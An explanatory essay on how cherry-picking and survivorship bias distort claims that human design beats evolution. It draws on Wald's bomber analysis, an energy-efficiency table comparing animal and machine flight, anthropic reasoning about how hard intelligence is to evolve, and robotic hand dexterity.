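# Cherry-picking and survivorship bias in examples of design beating evolution

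## The claim that design beats evolution, and how chosen examples can mislead

Natural selection is the process by which inherited traits that help organisms leave more offspring become more common over generations. It has solved many of the same practical problems as engineers. For example, birds and aircraft both fly, and eyes and cameras both form images. Some writers argue that deliberate design does better, usually citing aircraft, wheels, engines and computers. Others argue nearly the opposite, that nature's solutions are best and attempts to improve on them tend to backfire, and they have their own examples.

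How much to believe either view depends partly on how its supporters found their examples. Even if every success on a list is real, the list can give a false picture of how often success occurs.

### Three strengths of the claim

There are three versions of the claim that design beats evolution. The weak version is that engineers beat evolution on some problems, the majority version is that they beat it on most, and the universal version is that they beat it on any problem they seriously attempt. The three versions need quite different evidence, but a speaker can shift from one to another without noticing.

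One clear case establishes the weak version, so further examples add nothing, and it hardly matters how anyone chose them. The majority version is a claim about a proportion, so it needs a denominator. That requires a list of the problems from which the cases come, which statisticians call a sampling frame. Without that list, ten victories could be ten out of twelve or ten out of a thousand.

If the claim is that design always beats evolution when people seriously try, examples of success do little to support it, because a single failure would refute it. But when a project fails, a defender can reply that the effort was too small or is not finished yet. Unless somebody specifies in advance how much money, time and talent make an attempt serious, no failure can count against the claim.

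The claim often sounds stronger than it is. In his essay *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) repeats a remark by the biologist Cynthia Kenyon that an hour's work by a single graduate student can achieve some things that a billion years of evolution could not. This is the weak version of the claim, because it means only that some such things exist.

### A search without foresight

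In *Evolution and Tinkering*, the French biologist Jacob (1977) derives natural selection from two conditions that every organism must meet. It must reproduce, and its offspring resemble their parents without being identical to them. It must also draw matter and energy from its surroundings, and variants that do this better leave more descendants. This process can be described as a search because it produces candidates and keeps some of them, but nobody conducts it and no stage of it involves foresight.

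Evolution's search is slow and wasteful. Yudkowsky gives two standard formulas for a mutation whose bearers have, on average, 1 + s times as many children as everyone else. A single new copy has a chance of about 2s of spreading through the population. If it does spread, it takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations, where N is the population size. A mutation with a 3% advantage, which is large as mutations go, therefore has about a 6% chance of spreading and is otherwise lost by chance, even though it is an improvement. In a population of 100,000, it needs about 768 generations to spread.

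Evolution has even more difficulty with parts that depend on one another. Suppose mutation B gives a 5% advantage, but only to organisms that already carry mutation A. When 1% of the population carries A, the average advantage of B is 0.05%, and its chance of spreading is about one in a thousand. In general, A has to become common before B can start to spread.

A lineage can also get stuck at a local optimum, where every small change makes things worse although some large change would make them better. In *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021) tentatively suggest the human appendix as an example. People with genes for a small appendix have a higher risk of appendicitis, so a lineage that shrank the organ gradually would face that higher risk along the way. A surgeon avoids this by removing the whole organ at once.

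An engineer escapes several of these limits. Jacob lists three differences: the engineer works from a plan and foresees the product, has materials and machines made for the task, and, if competent, gets close to the best that the technology of the day allows. He compares selection to a tinkerer who makes something workable out of whatever lies around. Bostrom and colleagues add that an engineer can start from the goal, work backwards, and make all the necessary changes together. Engineers can also use solid pieces of metal. Some bacteria produce microscopic metal crystals but cannot join them into a continuous piece, which helps explain why humans lack titanium bones. Engineers can copy each other's designs too, whereas a fox lineage cannot borrow a snake's venom.

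The contrast between design and evolution can be overstated, because some variations can be more likely than others even though evolution has no foresight. Extended Evolutionary Synthesis' *Intelligent design without a creator?* gives the example of limb length. In some animals a mutation changes the front and hind limbs together, while in others it changes them separately, and a lineage of the first kind can become taller through a single change. Past selection may have shaped which kind of variation a lineage has, and so made some later problems easier to solve.

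According to *Comparison Between the Work of Synthetic Biologists and the Action of Evolution*, a paper in *Biological Theory*, people have used the image of evolution as a tinkerer both against creationism and to promote ambitious projects in synthetic biology, the engineering of living systems. Bostrom and colleagues think humans can improve on evolution in identifiable cases, but they caution that evolution has often achieved with primitive means what nobody can do with the latest technology.

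This gives good reason to expect that engineers will sometimes beat evolution, and some idea of where, but it doesn't show how often. Claiming that they win in most cases requires counting cases.

### Cherry-picking and survivorship bias

Cherry-picking means choosing examples because they favour a conclusion and leaving out those that do not. Survivorship bias means judging from cases that passed a filter without seeing the ones it removed. It can mislead even an honest observer who uses every visible case, because the filter has already removed the others. A visitor to a modern city, for example, sees machines that worked well enough for people to keep making them, but not the designs that people abandoned.

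The standard illustration of survivorship bias is a Second World War story about Abraham Wald, a mathematician in the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University. In the popular story, the military notes where returning bombers have the most bullet holes and proposes to put armour there. Wald objects that the armour should go where the holes are few, because planes hit in those places did not come back. Retellings disagree on details such as where most of the damage was. It is on the wings and tail in the version in Plus Magazine, a popular mathematics magazine, and on the fuselage in the version that the mathematician Casselman criticizes in *The Legend of Abraham Wald*.

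Wald's own papers are eight dry technical memoranda, which the Center for Naval Analyses, a research organisation working for the US Navy, published as *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (Wald, 1980). Only one works out the vulnerability of separate parts of the aircraft, and it uses a hypothetical example in which 359 of 400 bombers return: 240 without a hit, 68 with one hit, 29 with two, 12 with three and 10 with four.

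Wald assumed that every hit leaves a plane flying with the same probability q, whatever hits came before. A plane that takes two hits then returns with probability q², so if 29 such planes returned, about 29/q² must have taken two hits in the first place. The same reasoning applies to the other groups. Since 160 planes took at least one hit (400 less the 240 that took none), the groups must add up to 160:

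68/q + 29/q² + 12/q³ + 10/q⁴ = 160

The solution is q = 0.85, near enough. An average hit downs the plane 15% of the time.

Wald looked for the weak points by comparing where the hits should fall with where they turned up. He assumed that hits land on each part in proportion to its exposed area. The engines make up 27% of the area but have only 19% of the 202 hits on returning planes. The shortfall comes from planes that took engine hits and went down. The probability of surviving an engine hit is 0.85 × 0.193/0.269, or 0.61.

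| Part | Share of exposed area | Share of hits on returning planes | Chance that one hit downs the plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engines | 27% | 19% | 39% |
| Fuselage | 35% | 39% | 5% |
| Fuel system | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Other parts | 23% | 27% | 2% |

An officer who considered only the holes would have armoured the fuselage, which had twice as many holes as the engines, even though a hit there was far less dangerous.

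So the reasoning in the legend is Wald's, but the scene is not on record. He gave no advice about armour in the memoranda, and Casselman notes that the group generally answered the questions it received and left military decisions to the military. In a postscript, however, Casselman softened his verdict after the statistician Stephen Stigler pointed him to a note by W. Allen Wallis, who had worked in the group and wrote its history. Decades after the event, Wallis recalled that the military was inclined to protect the parts with the most hits, and that Wald's method started from the assumption that hits fall evenly.

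The lack of advice in the memoranda also doesn't prove that Wald never gave any. Wallis kept a box of loose papers when the group's office closed in 1946, and Phil DePoy of the Center for Naval Analyses later saved only the package by Wald, so the surviving evidence about Wald is itself a selected sample.

Wald could correct for the missing planes because, besides the holes in the returning planes, he knew how many planes had set out and had a reasonable estimate of where hits would land if no planes were lost. People who compare design with evolution seldom have similar information. The equivalent of the 400 bombers would be a list of all the problems that engineers took on, including those they gave up on.

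### How far selective citation can shift the picture

A small calculation gives an idea of the size of the distortion. Suppose that engineers win a share p of all problems, and that writers cite a given win r times as often as a given loss. The share of wins among the cited examples is then

pr / (pr + 1 − p)

Suppose engineers beat evolution on 40 of 100 problems and lose on the other 60, so that p = 0.4. Writers mention 36 of the 40 wins (90%) and 6 of the 60 losses (10%), so that r = 9. Of the 42 examples a reader sees, 36 (86%) are wins for design. The claim that design wins on most problems is false in this case, but the published examples make it look well supported.

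The same formula applies if writers who admire nature cite each of the engineers' losses nine times as often as each win. Then r is 1/9, and wins make up only 7% of the cited examples. Two groups of readers could therefore see only true examples and still put the engineers' share of wins at 86% and 7%, when it is really 40%.

A reader usually knows the share of wins among the cited examples and wants to know p, the share among all problems. Estimating p requires a guess at r, how many times more likely a win is to be cited than a loss. If 86% of the cited cases are wins, p is 67% when r is 3, 40% when r is 9, and 23% when r is 20. The value of 9 is only an illustration. But r can easily exceed 1 without anyone acting in bad faith, since a successful machine acquires a name and millions of users while a failed one may leave only an unpublished report. If ten writers all cite the aeroplane,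 they have still supplied only one problem.

The formula simplifies by counting every problem as either a win or a loss and weighting all problems equally. This assumes that someone has already settled what counts as a problem and what counts as winning.

### Four choices where bias can enter

Anyone who compares an evolved solution with an engineered one has to choose the problem, the metric, the system boundary and the date, and each choice can favour either side.

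The choice of problems matters most for the claim that design usually beats evolution. Problems taken from a history of technology will mostly be ones that engineers managed to solve, and problems taken from a zoology textbook will mostly be ones that animals solve well. Survivorship bias affects the zoology as much as the engineering. Jacob cites an estimate of around five hundred million extinct species against a few million living animal species, so living animals are a small remnant of what evolution produced. The best protection against this bias is to draw the problems by a fixed rule from a list compiled for another purpose.

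The metric is the quantity used to compare the two solutions, such as top speed or energy used per kilometre. Engineers often have an advantage because they build to the metric that people care about, whereas natural selection acts on the number of surviving descendants. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to a mediocre technician who could never design a good car but could turn a BMW into a crude rain collector, improving it by the standard of collecting rain.

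A metric can also favour nature, if it rewards something organisms must do to live, such as running on little food. A design that wins on one metric may do worse on another. The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass and uses about 20% of its energy, so a larger one would have required food that our ancestors often did not have. A design is Pareto-optimal when nobody can improve it on one measure without making it worse on another. A design that beats a Pareto-optimal one on a single measure may only make a different trade-off.

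Whether design beats evolution can depend on the system boundary, which is the decision about what counts as part of the machine or the animal. Yudkowsky is scornful of evolution as a designer, but he concedes that nobody can build a self-replicating system the size of a butterfly. One reader replied that a well-equipped machine shop, with a smelter and a set of blueprints, could probably make all its own component parts from natural materials. The reader admitted that the shop would need human workers, but pointed out that some insects can reproduce only as parasites on other species. The shop reproduces itself only if the workers count as part of it, and even then it is much larger than a butterfly. A critic who excludes the workers should in fairness also consider that the butterfly depends on plants for food.

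The date of a comparison between design and evolution affects both sides, since machines change quickly and organisms change slowly in surroundings that may change fast. Bostrom and colleagues report a claim that medicine did more harm than good until about 1900. If so, a writer who compared doctors with the body's own powers of recovery in 1880 would have concluded that the body did better, and drawn a lesson about the wisdom of nature that no longer held once medicine improved.

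Comparing design and evolution at a late date can also be unfair to evolution. The human appetite for rich food and the tendency to store fat look like faults where food is plentiful, but they served people well when it was scarce. Yudkowsky writes that the balance tips further towards technology with every decade. That may be true, but it is a forecast about problems that engineers have yet to solve, and a writer who counts them as wins for design today is relying on results that don't exist yet.

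## The usual examples: aircraft, wheels, engines and computers

In 1976 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that the existence of intelligent animals should give people confidence that they can build intelligent machines, just as birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible before anyone built an aeroplane. Shulman and Bostrom (2012) quote the passage in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* as an early version of the argument that engineers can repeat what evolution has done.

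Moravec (1978) also compared computers with engines, writing in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* that thinking machines would extend the mind as energy machinery had extended the muscles. He admitted that after thirty years of effort, machines seemed no closer to human performance in most areas. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"* (1976), an early reader of his argument, probably the AI pioneer John McCarthy, replied that the ideas of the day might fall short even with a billion times the processing power, a thousand times more than Moravec thought necessary.

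Moravec (1998) reported that computers' capacity to handle information had been growing about ten million times faster than the capacity of nervous systems had grown during our evolution. He also reported that the computers inside advanced AI and robotic systems had been stuck for decades at roughly the power of an insect's brain. Both claims can be true, because the first is about how fast computers were improving and the second is about how powerful they had become.

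In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) argues, without using machines as examples, that since evolution produced human-level intelligence, people can too "before long", by which he means within centuries. His reason is that evolution works without intelligence or forethought, so people, who have both, should in principle be much faster.

Yudkowsky gives the fullest list. In *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, he names eight cases where human technology far surpasses biology: wheels, steel, guns, knives, pointy sticks, rockets, transistors and nuclear power plants. He makes one specific concession, that nobody can build a self-replicating system the size of a butterfly. His 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, which attacks forecasts of AI that start from biology, uses cars, planes and telescopes as examples.

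### What the examples share

Most of these machines do one job that a single number can describe, such as a car's top speed, a rocket's thrust or the amount of light a telescope gathers. An engineer can sacrifice almost everything else to improve that number, but organs rarely have such a simple job. Nautilus' *Most Bird Wings Aren't Optimized for Flight* (2026) describes a study in which University of Bristol researchers mapped the wing shapes that could in theory exist and found that most bird wings are not the best ones for flying. The article lists ancestry, physical constraints and trade-offs among the reasons evolved designs can look odd.

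Many of the examples are also large, or need large equipment to make. Steel is made in furnaces, and no nuclear power plant is as small as a mouse. Modern transistors are far smaller than a living cell, but the factories that make them are enormous.

The machines also depend on people for fuel and upkeep. A car needs refineries, roads and mechanics, and its wheels work poorly on a steep, boggy hillside. An animal finds its own food and repairs most damage to its body.

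Finally, governments and companies wanted aircraft, rockets, reactors and computers badly enough to spend heavily on them for decades, often for military reasons. Anyone who lists the machines around them is therefore listing problems that attracted money and were solved with it.

Engineers may have beaten evolution with aircraft, wheels, engines and computers because they had a single measurable goal, few limits on size, outside support and plenty of funding. If so, these examples are good evidence about problems that share those features, and much weaker evidence about other problems.

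The items also differ in whether evolution ever produced anything comparable. Birds, bats and insects fly, muscles do the work of engines, and brains process information. Claws, teeth and thorns serve as knives and pointed sticks. Evolution has produced wheels too. Yudkowsky writes that it has invented a freely rotating wheel three times. In a comment below the essay he names two of them, having forgotten the third: ATP synthase, a molecular machine that makes the cell's main energy-carrying molecule, and the bacterial flagellum, a rotating tail that drives some bacteria through liquid. One reader objected that the wheel people marvel at is an axle that carries a heavy load, and that he could think of no such wheel in nature.

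Steel, space rockets and nuclear power plants have no evolved counterpart. As far as anyone knows, no partial step toward a reactor ever helped a lineage leave more descendants. These examples show that engineers can make things evolution didn't, which is a real advantage of design, but they don't show that design does the same job better. A writer who counts them as wins for design should also count as wins for nature everything that organisms do and engineers have never tried to match.

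### Flight, with numbers

Flight is the best item on the list to examine closely, because both evolution and human designers have achieved it and someone has tried to compare the results. AI Impacts (2020), a research group interested in what evolution can teach people about future AI, compared two animals with nine machines and added a tenth machine in 2022. The work is part of its wider project, *Comparison of naturally evolved and engineered solutions*.

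The group used two metrics. The first is distance travelled per unit of energy, in metres per kilojoule (m/kJ). The second multiplies that by the flyer's mass, in kilogram-metres per joule (kg·m/J), so that moving a heavier body counts for more. The table gives the middle estimates, with the range in brackets where the inputs were uncertain.

| Flyer | Mass × distance per energy (kg·m/J) | Distance per energy (m/kJ) |
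|---|---|---|
| Monarch butterfly | 0.21 (0.065–0.36) | 350,000 (100,000–600,000) |
| Wandering albatross | 2.2 (1.4–3.0) | 240 |
| Spirit of Butts' Farm (model aeroplane that crossed the Atlantic) | 0.12 (0.086–0.16) | 32 |
| Gossamer Albatross (human-powered aircraft) | 0.32 (0.19–0.46) | 3.3 (2–4.6) |
| Paramotor (paraglider with a propeller) | 0.079 (0.058–0.1) | 0.36 |
| Wright Model B | 0.078 (0.036–0.12) | 0.16 (0.1–0.21) |
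| Wright Flyer | 0.042 (0.022–0.061) | 0.13 (0.08–0.18) |
| P-51 Mustang | 0.38 (0.25–0.5) | 0.083 (0.073–0.092) |
| Vickers Vimy | 0.17 (0.081–0.25) | 0.038 (0.025–0.05) |
| Airbus A320 | 0.47 (0.33–0.61) | 0.0078 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 0.61 (0.39–0.83) | 0.0021 |
| Airbus Zephyr S (solar-powered drone) | 111.7 | 1,490 |

Zephyr scores about 50 times higher than the albatross on mass times distance per unit of energy, a difference AI Impacts rounds up to two orders of magnitude. But the monarch butterfly flies roughly 200 times as far as Zephyr per unit of energy.

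The ranking reverses because of the difference in mass. Zephyr weighs about 75 kg and the butterfly 0.6 g, so Zephyr is 125,000 times heavier. The butterfly flies about 235 times as far per joule, but multiplying distance by mass puts Zephyr ahead by a factor of about 530 (125,000/235).

Some elementary physics explains why the two metrics behave so differently. In steady level flight, an aircraft of mass m has to overcome a drag equal to its weight, mg, divided by its glide ratio, L/D (the number of metres it can glide forward for each metre it sinks). If a fraction η of the fuel's energy becomes useful work, then

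distance per energy = η(L/D) / mg

mass × distance per energy = η(L/D) / g

Mass times distance per energy therefore measures how good the wings and engine are. Distance per energy is mainly higher for lighter flyers, so the right-hand column is close to a list sorted by weight. The original version of the comparison, AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020), reported that all entries fell within two orders of magnitude on the first measure and spread over more than eight on the second.

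Which metric is better depends on the job. An airline wants to move mass in the form of passengers and freight, though the table counts the mass of the whole aircraft. A migrating butterfly needs to move little besides itself.

### How the solar aircraft got its score

The formula can also be used to check the entries. For the Boeing 747, multiplying 0.61 by g (9.8) gives 6, about right for a jet with a glide ratio near 17 that turns a third of its fuel energy into useful work. For Zephyr, the same calculation gives almost 1,100. Even with a perfect motor, it would need a glide ratio that high, and the best gliders reach about 70, so Zephyr must have used energy that the table leaves out.

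AI Impacts' *Energy efficiency of Airbus Zephyr S* (2022) overstates the aircraft's efficiency because it divides the distance flown over several weeks by the energy in one full battery charge. Zephyr carries 24 kg of batteries that hold 435 watt-hours per kilogram, or about 37,600 kJ in all. In 2022 it flew 56,000 km, which gives 1,490 m/kJ. The aircraft runs exclusively on solar power and stores some of it to fly at night, according to Airbus' *High-altitude flight powered by the sun*, so the batteries hold only a single night's supply.

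AI Impacts gives the flight as 26 days, but the US Army report it quotes gives 1,500 flight hours, or about 62 days. The previous record was just under 26 days. If the batteries went from full to empty every night, they delivered about 2.35 million kJ over the flight, which gives Zephyr rough corrected scores of 24 m/kJ and 1.8 kg·m/J. These are too low if the batteries never ran flat, and too high to the extent that the panels powered the motor directly by day.

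A score of 1.8 is within the albatross's range of 1.4 to 3.0, so the fifty-fold advantage roughly disappears. On distance per energy, Zephyr is slightly worse than the model aeroplane, and the monarch's lead over it grows from about 200 to about 15,000.

AI Impacts did disclose that it left out the energy that albatrosses and butterflies get from air currents and that Zephyr gets from sunlight. This certainly raises the albatross's score. According to Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution's *New Research Unlocks Clues About the Iconic Flight of the Wandering Albatross* (2022), the bird hardly flaps its wings and gains energy from wind shear, the change in wind speed with height above the sea. If muscle turns about a quarter of its fuel into work, the albatross would need a glide ratio of more than 80 to score 2.2 without the wind's help, which is far beyond any bird.

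Even so, the rule favours Zephyr. Fernandez (2020), in *Energy efficiency of wandering albatross flight*, divided the bird's average ground speed, 12 metres per second, by the rate at which it burns energy in flight, about 0.05 kJ per second. That rate covers every hour in the air, including energy from any fish the bird eats on the way. The equivalent for Zephyr would be the rate at which its motor uses electricity. Because the rule counts only one charge for Zephyr, its score depends on how long it stays up. With the same wing and motor, a one-day flight would score 1.8 kg·m/J and a year-long flight about 650.

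The butterfly's figure is shaky too, though its lead is more robust. AI Impacts' *Energy efficiency of monarch butterfly flight* (2020) combines speeds and rates of energy use from a few papers that the group found confusing, and takes the energy use of hard flapping from another kind of butterfly. The high estimate assumes that the monarch soars 85% of the time, using little more energy than it does at rest. This assumption matters because flapping uses 24 to 31 times as much energy as soaring, according to estimates in University of Toronto Mississauga's *Tactics and Vectors 98/99*. But the estimates for powered flight alone are about 99,000 m/kJ for sustained flapping and 143,000 m/kJ for gentle cruising, so even without soaring the monarch would be about 66 times ahead of Zephyr's uncorrected score and thousands of times ahead of every other machine in the table.

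Comparing flyers of similar size might be more useful. A researcher quoted in the University of Alabama in Huntsville's *Undulating flight saves Monarchs energy, says award-winning study with drone implications* said that even state-of-the-art drones could not match the range of the monarch's migration, which can be 3,000 km. AI Impacts wanted to include microdrones but found no data on them.

### How the entries got into the table

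The group says it chose its entries informally. It started with the Boeing 747, the albatross and the monarch butterfly, choosing the two animals because they are known for flying long distances. All three had surprisingly similar scores on mass times distance per energy, so the group then looked for machines that engineers had built for fuel economy or to set records. It also included several other planes "for reasons that are now obscure".

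At that stage the best animal was 2 to 8 times better than the best machine on mass times distance per energy, and 3,000 to 20,000 times better on distance per energy. In *flights of wonder*, a post announcing the result, the project's editor wrote that evolution had mostly won. In October 2022 the group added Zephyr because it "stands out as a very efficient plane", which put machines ahead on the first measure.

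It is fair to add a strong machine when the aim is to find the best one, but the search for animals has to be as thorough, and nobody added a third animal. If animals and machines were equally good and all twelve entries were random picks, a machine would still come top ten times out of twelve on average, because ten of the entries are machines.

AI Impacts calls its results weak evidence about the best that engineers or evolution could do, because the sample is small and neither had optimized purely for these metrics. For example, the paramotor was competing for a record open only to paramotors, and the Gossamer Albatross had to carry a person.

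### The filter on evolution's side

Writers who cite the human brain as proof of what evolution can do also have a selection problem. Shulman and Bostrom describe two possibilities. In one, small improvements lead smoothly from primitive nervous systems to human-level intelligence, which evolves on most planets with life. In the other, workable designs are so rare that it evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. In either case, everyone able to ask the question lives on a planet where intelligence evolved, so its evolution here doesn't alone show which possibility is true.

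This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only some outcomes leave anyone to observe them. It resembles Wald's problem of the missing bombers, except that Wald knew how many planes had set out, and nobody knows how many planets failed to produce observers.

The effect doesn't hide the difficulty of everything that evolved. Suppose echolocation appears either on 1% of planets with observers like us or on all of them, and both possibilities seem equally likely at first. Finding it on Earth makes the second possibility 100 times as likely as the first, because we would be here whether or not bats could echolocate. The same reasoning should apply to flight. None of our ancestors flew, and flight evolved separately in insects, birds and bats, so it probably isn't very hard to evolve. Moravec's analogy therefore compares flight, whose difficulty we can judge from the evolutionary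 record, with intelligence, whose difficulty we may not be able to judge that way.

How much this weakens the evolutionary argument depends on an unsettled question about how people should reason from their own existence. Shulman and Bostrom consider two approaches. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, people should reason as if they were a random sample from all the observers in some reference class, such as all intelligent beings, which makes our own evolution uninformative. The Self-Indication Assumption adds that people should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. Since far more planets would have observers like us if intelligence evolved easily, this assumption makes easy evolution about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely as hard evolution, enough to outweigh almost any contrary evidence. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion from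 so little evidence.

For those who accept only the Self-Sampling Assumption, "How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?" offers evidence from convergent evolution, in which separate lineages arrive at the same ability. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses have memory and use tools. Crows and elephants, also distant relatives of ours, use tools too. Intelligence had to evolve only once for observers to exist, so the extra cases are evidence that some of the steps were not very hard. But all these animals inherited nervous systems, which evolved only once, and none of them has reached human-level intelligence, so there may still have been extraordinary luck before the common ancestor or in the last stretch to humans.

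The second kind of evidence comes from timing. A step is hard if it would normally take longer than the whole period in which Earth is habitable. Among planets where all n hard steps happened within that period, the chance that they finished in its first fraction f is fⁿ. Intelligence took about 4.5 billion years to appear on Earth, which may have about 1.1 billion habitable years left, so f is about 0.8. With seven hard steps, only about 21% of these planets would have finished as early as Earth did, and with a hundred, less than one in a billion would have. So there were probably not hundreds of hard steps, though there may have been a few.

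Our late arrival is also some evidence that intelligence is not very easy to evolve, because it would be odd for us to arrive so late if intelligence usually appeared quickly. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the selection effect does not cripple the evolutionary argument, but that without the Self-Indication Assumption the evidence is still consistent with intelligence being extremely hard to evolve.

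### Existence proofs and general records

An existence proof is a working example that shows something is physically possible. Some arguments from evolution need only an existence proof. One bird is enough to refute the claim that nothing heavier than air can fly, and one human brain is enough to show that matter can produce human-level intelligence. Neither cherry-picking nor the observation selection effect weakens such an argument, because brains are possible even if they evolved on only one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

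An existence proof shows that something is possible, however, not how soon engineers will do it. People had watched birds throughout human history before the Wright brothers flew in 1903. Concluding that engineers will soon match evolution requires an assumption about engineers, and Shulman and Bostrom point out that the evidence for it has to come from outside the evolutionary argument. They add that someone who was optimistic enough about engineers wouldn't need the argument, since they could expect engineers to solve even problems that were extremely hard for evolution. The list of aircraft, wheels and computers is usually offered as evidence about engineers, so it matters how the examples were chosen.

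A more modest argument is that a crude design may be good enough. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* imagines a sceptic before powered flight who doubts that people will soon build flying machines, because nobody understands how birds soar or keep their balance. The flight table supports the argument against this sceptic, however one scores Zephyr, because the Wright Flyer flew despite being about 50 times worse than an albatross on mass times distance per unit of energy.

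Other arguments depend on how engineers and evolution compare in general. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* describes how Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, used such a comparison in her 2020 forecast of AI. She assumed the human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, looked at a set of evolved and designed systems, and estimated that a machine would need ten times as many operations to do the same work. That factor of ten is only as reliable as the set of examples behind it. The flight pages alone could justify a factor of anywhere from 2 to 20,000 in evolution's favor or, after Zephyr arrived, a factor of 50 in the engineers' favor.

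## Hands: grasping and handling objects

None of the eight technologies on Yudkowsky's list does the general work of a hand, although engineers have spent more than sixty years trying to build one that does. By 1961 Heinrich Ernst, a doctoral student at MIT, had a computer-controlled arm and hand that could pick up blocks and stack them. The roboticist Rodney Brooks writes in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that handling objects was very hard for Ernst and has been hard for every robotics researcher since.

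Hands do many different things, from threading a needle to carrying a suitcase, so a comparison between hands and machines depends heavily on the choice of tasks.

### Why handling objects is hard

Hands have many moving parts to coordinate. The human hand has 27 degrees of freedom, or independent ways its parts can move, according to *Bioengineered Interfaces for Peripheral Nerve Sensory Restoration*. A simple robot gripper has one, because its two fingers can only move together or apart.

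The forces on a hand also change abruptly. A finger moving through air meets almost no resistance, but once it touches an object, the force can become large within a millimetre. If a fingertip and an object together give way by one millimetre for every 10 newtons, a one-millimetre error in the finger's position changes the force by 10 newtons, about the weight of a litre of water. Rivière and Denain (2026) point out in *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for the research organisation Epoch AI, that a robot can be 10 cm off when it crosses a room but not when it grasps a glass.

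Slippery objects need a firmer grip, and a robot can't easily see how slippery something is. Two fingers holding an object of mass m must each press with a force of at least

mg / 2μ

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and μ is the coefficient of friction between finger and object. A 200 g glass needs about 2 newtons from each finger if μ is 0.5, and about 5 newtons if water lowers μ to 0.2. Always squeezing hard would prevent slipping, but it would also break eggs.

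Soft objects change shape as they move. A wooden block can rest on any of its six sides, whereas a towel can bunch up in countless ways. Fung (2026) explains in *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* that when a robot lifts one corner of a T-shirt, the rest of the shirt moves too, and another garment may hide a sleeve.

People deal with much of this by touch. Brooks cites an estimate of about 17,000 touch receptors in the hairless skin of the hand, with about 1,000 in each fingertip. *Data-driven design guide for vibrotactile display layouts by continuous mapping* reports up to 241 touch fibres per square centimetre in the fingertips and about 58 in the palm. The fingertip figures agree if the sensitive skin of a fingertip covers about four square centimetres.

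The four types of receptor respond respectively to pressure, flutter, high-frequency vibration and sustained deformation of the skin, according to *A Survey of Multifingered Robotic Manipulation*. *Slowly‐adapting type II afferents contribute to conscious touch sensation in humans* reports that the last type also carries information about grip force. Sensors in the muscles and tendons add information about stretch and tension.

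Brooks describes a demonstration from the Swedish laboratory of touch researcher Roland Johansson. A woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic numbs her fingertips, she fumbles, fails to pick up a fallen match and takes about four times as long. The demonstration involves one person who had learned the task with touch, so it doesn't show how well a machine could learn it without touch.

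Robot hands vary widely in complexity. The two-fingered gripper dates from the mid-1960s and is still the most common kind. Brooks writes that nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial use. In research laboratories, the five-fingered Shadow Dexterous Hand has 24 joints and 20 independently driven movements, not far below the human count.

Touch sensing is harder to compare. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that fingertip sensors in Figure 03, a humanoid robot from the Californian company Figure, can detect forces as light as three grams. But sensitivity to light forces is only part of touch. A human fingertip also detects where contact occurs, whether the object is slipping and which way the skin is stretching.

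### Machines built for one job

When the job is fixed in advance, machines can far outperform hands. In 2025, students at Purdue University built a machine that solved a scrambled Rubik's cube in 0.103 seconds, while the fastest people take about three seconds. Its motors attach directly to the faces of the cube, so it never has to pick the cube up or keep hold of it.

OpenAI attempted the same puzzle in 2019 with a Shadow robotic hand. It trained a neural network in simulation, varying properties such as friction and the size of the cube so that the network would also work on a real cube. A conventional algorithm worked out which faces to turn, and the network only carried out the turns. The hand solved the cube in 60% of attempts when the scramble took 15 turns to undo, but in only 20% when it took 26. Its task was closer to ordinary handling than the Purdue machine's, because the hand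 could drop the cube, but it was far slower and less reliable.

Factories prefer the first approach. Delta robots, which hang light arms above a conveyor belt, can move more than a hundred small items a minute. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* cites an industry count of five million industrial robots at work in 2025. Most of these robots repeat programmed movements and would fail if someone moved the parts.

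The table compares people with machines that have some ability to adapt. Rivière and Denain collected the figures, several of which are company claims.

| Task | Machine | Success rate | Speed compared with a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking and stowing varied warehouse items | Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm | Over 99% | Close to equal |
| Folding napkins for 24 hours | DYNA Robotics' DYNA-1 | 99.4% | 60% |
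| Plugging connectors into battery packs | CATL's humanoid robots | 99% | Equal |
| Sorting packages for an hour | Figure's humanoid robot | 95% | About 25% |
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | Physical Intelligence's robot | 95% | About 20% for simple items |
| Threading shoelaces through eyelets | ByteDance's GR-RL | 83% | About 20% |
| Folding harder items such as jeans | Physical Intelligence's robot | 75% | 10% or less |

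Vulcan's success rate is an estimate for warehouse robots of its kind, based on interviews with roboticists. Vulcan works in a zone without people and calls for help when it can't handle an item. It is still a win for engineers on a task with thousands of different objects, because a robot that works nearly as fast as a person and takes no breaks gets more done in a day.

### Unfamiliar objects and unfamiliar homes

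A robot's policy is the program that turns what the robot senses into its next movement. Since about 2023, many researchers have tried to build generalist policies, which learn from large collections of examples and are meant to do many tasks in many places.

Company videos are weak evidence of how well robots handle objects because a company can release the attempt that worked and withhold the others. People may also be controlling the robots remotely. Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won’t catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026) says human operators were almost certainly controlling the Tesla robots that served drinks at a 2024 event.

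In *RoboArena*, Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) tried to remove this kind of selection. Evaluators at seven universities chose their own tasks and scenes, ran two policies one after the other without knowing which was which, and recorded which did better. The study covered 612 comparisons, and running all seven policies on every task took 4,284 attempts. A conventional test with 17 fixed tasks ranked the policies less accurately than the blind comparisons did.

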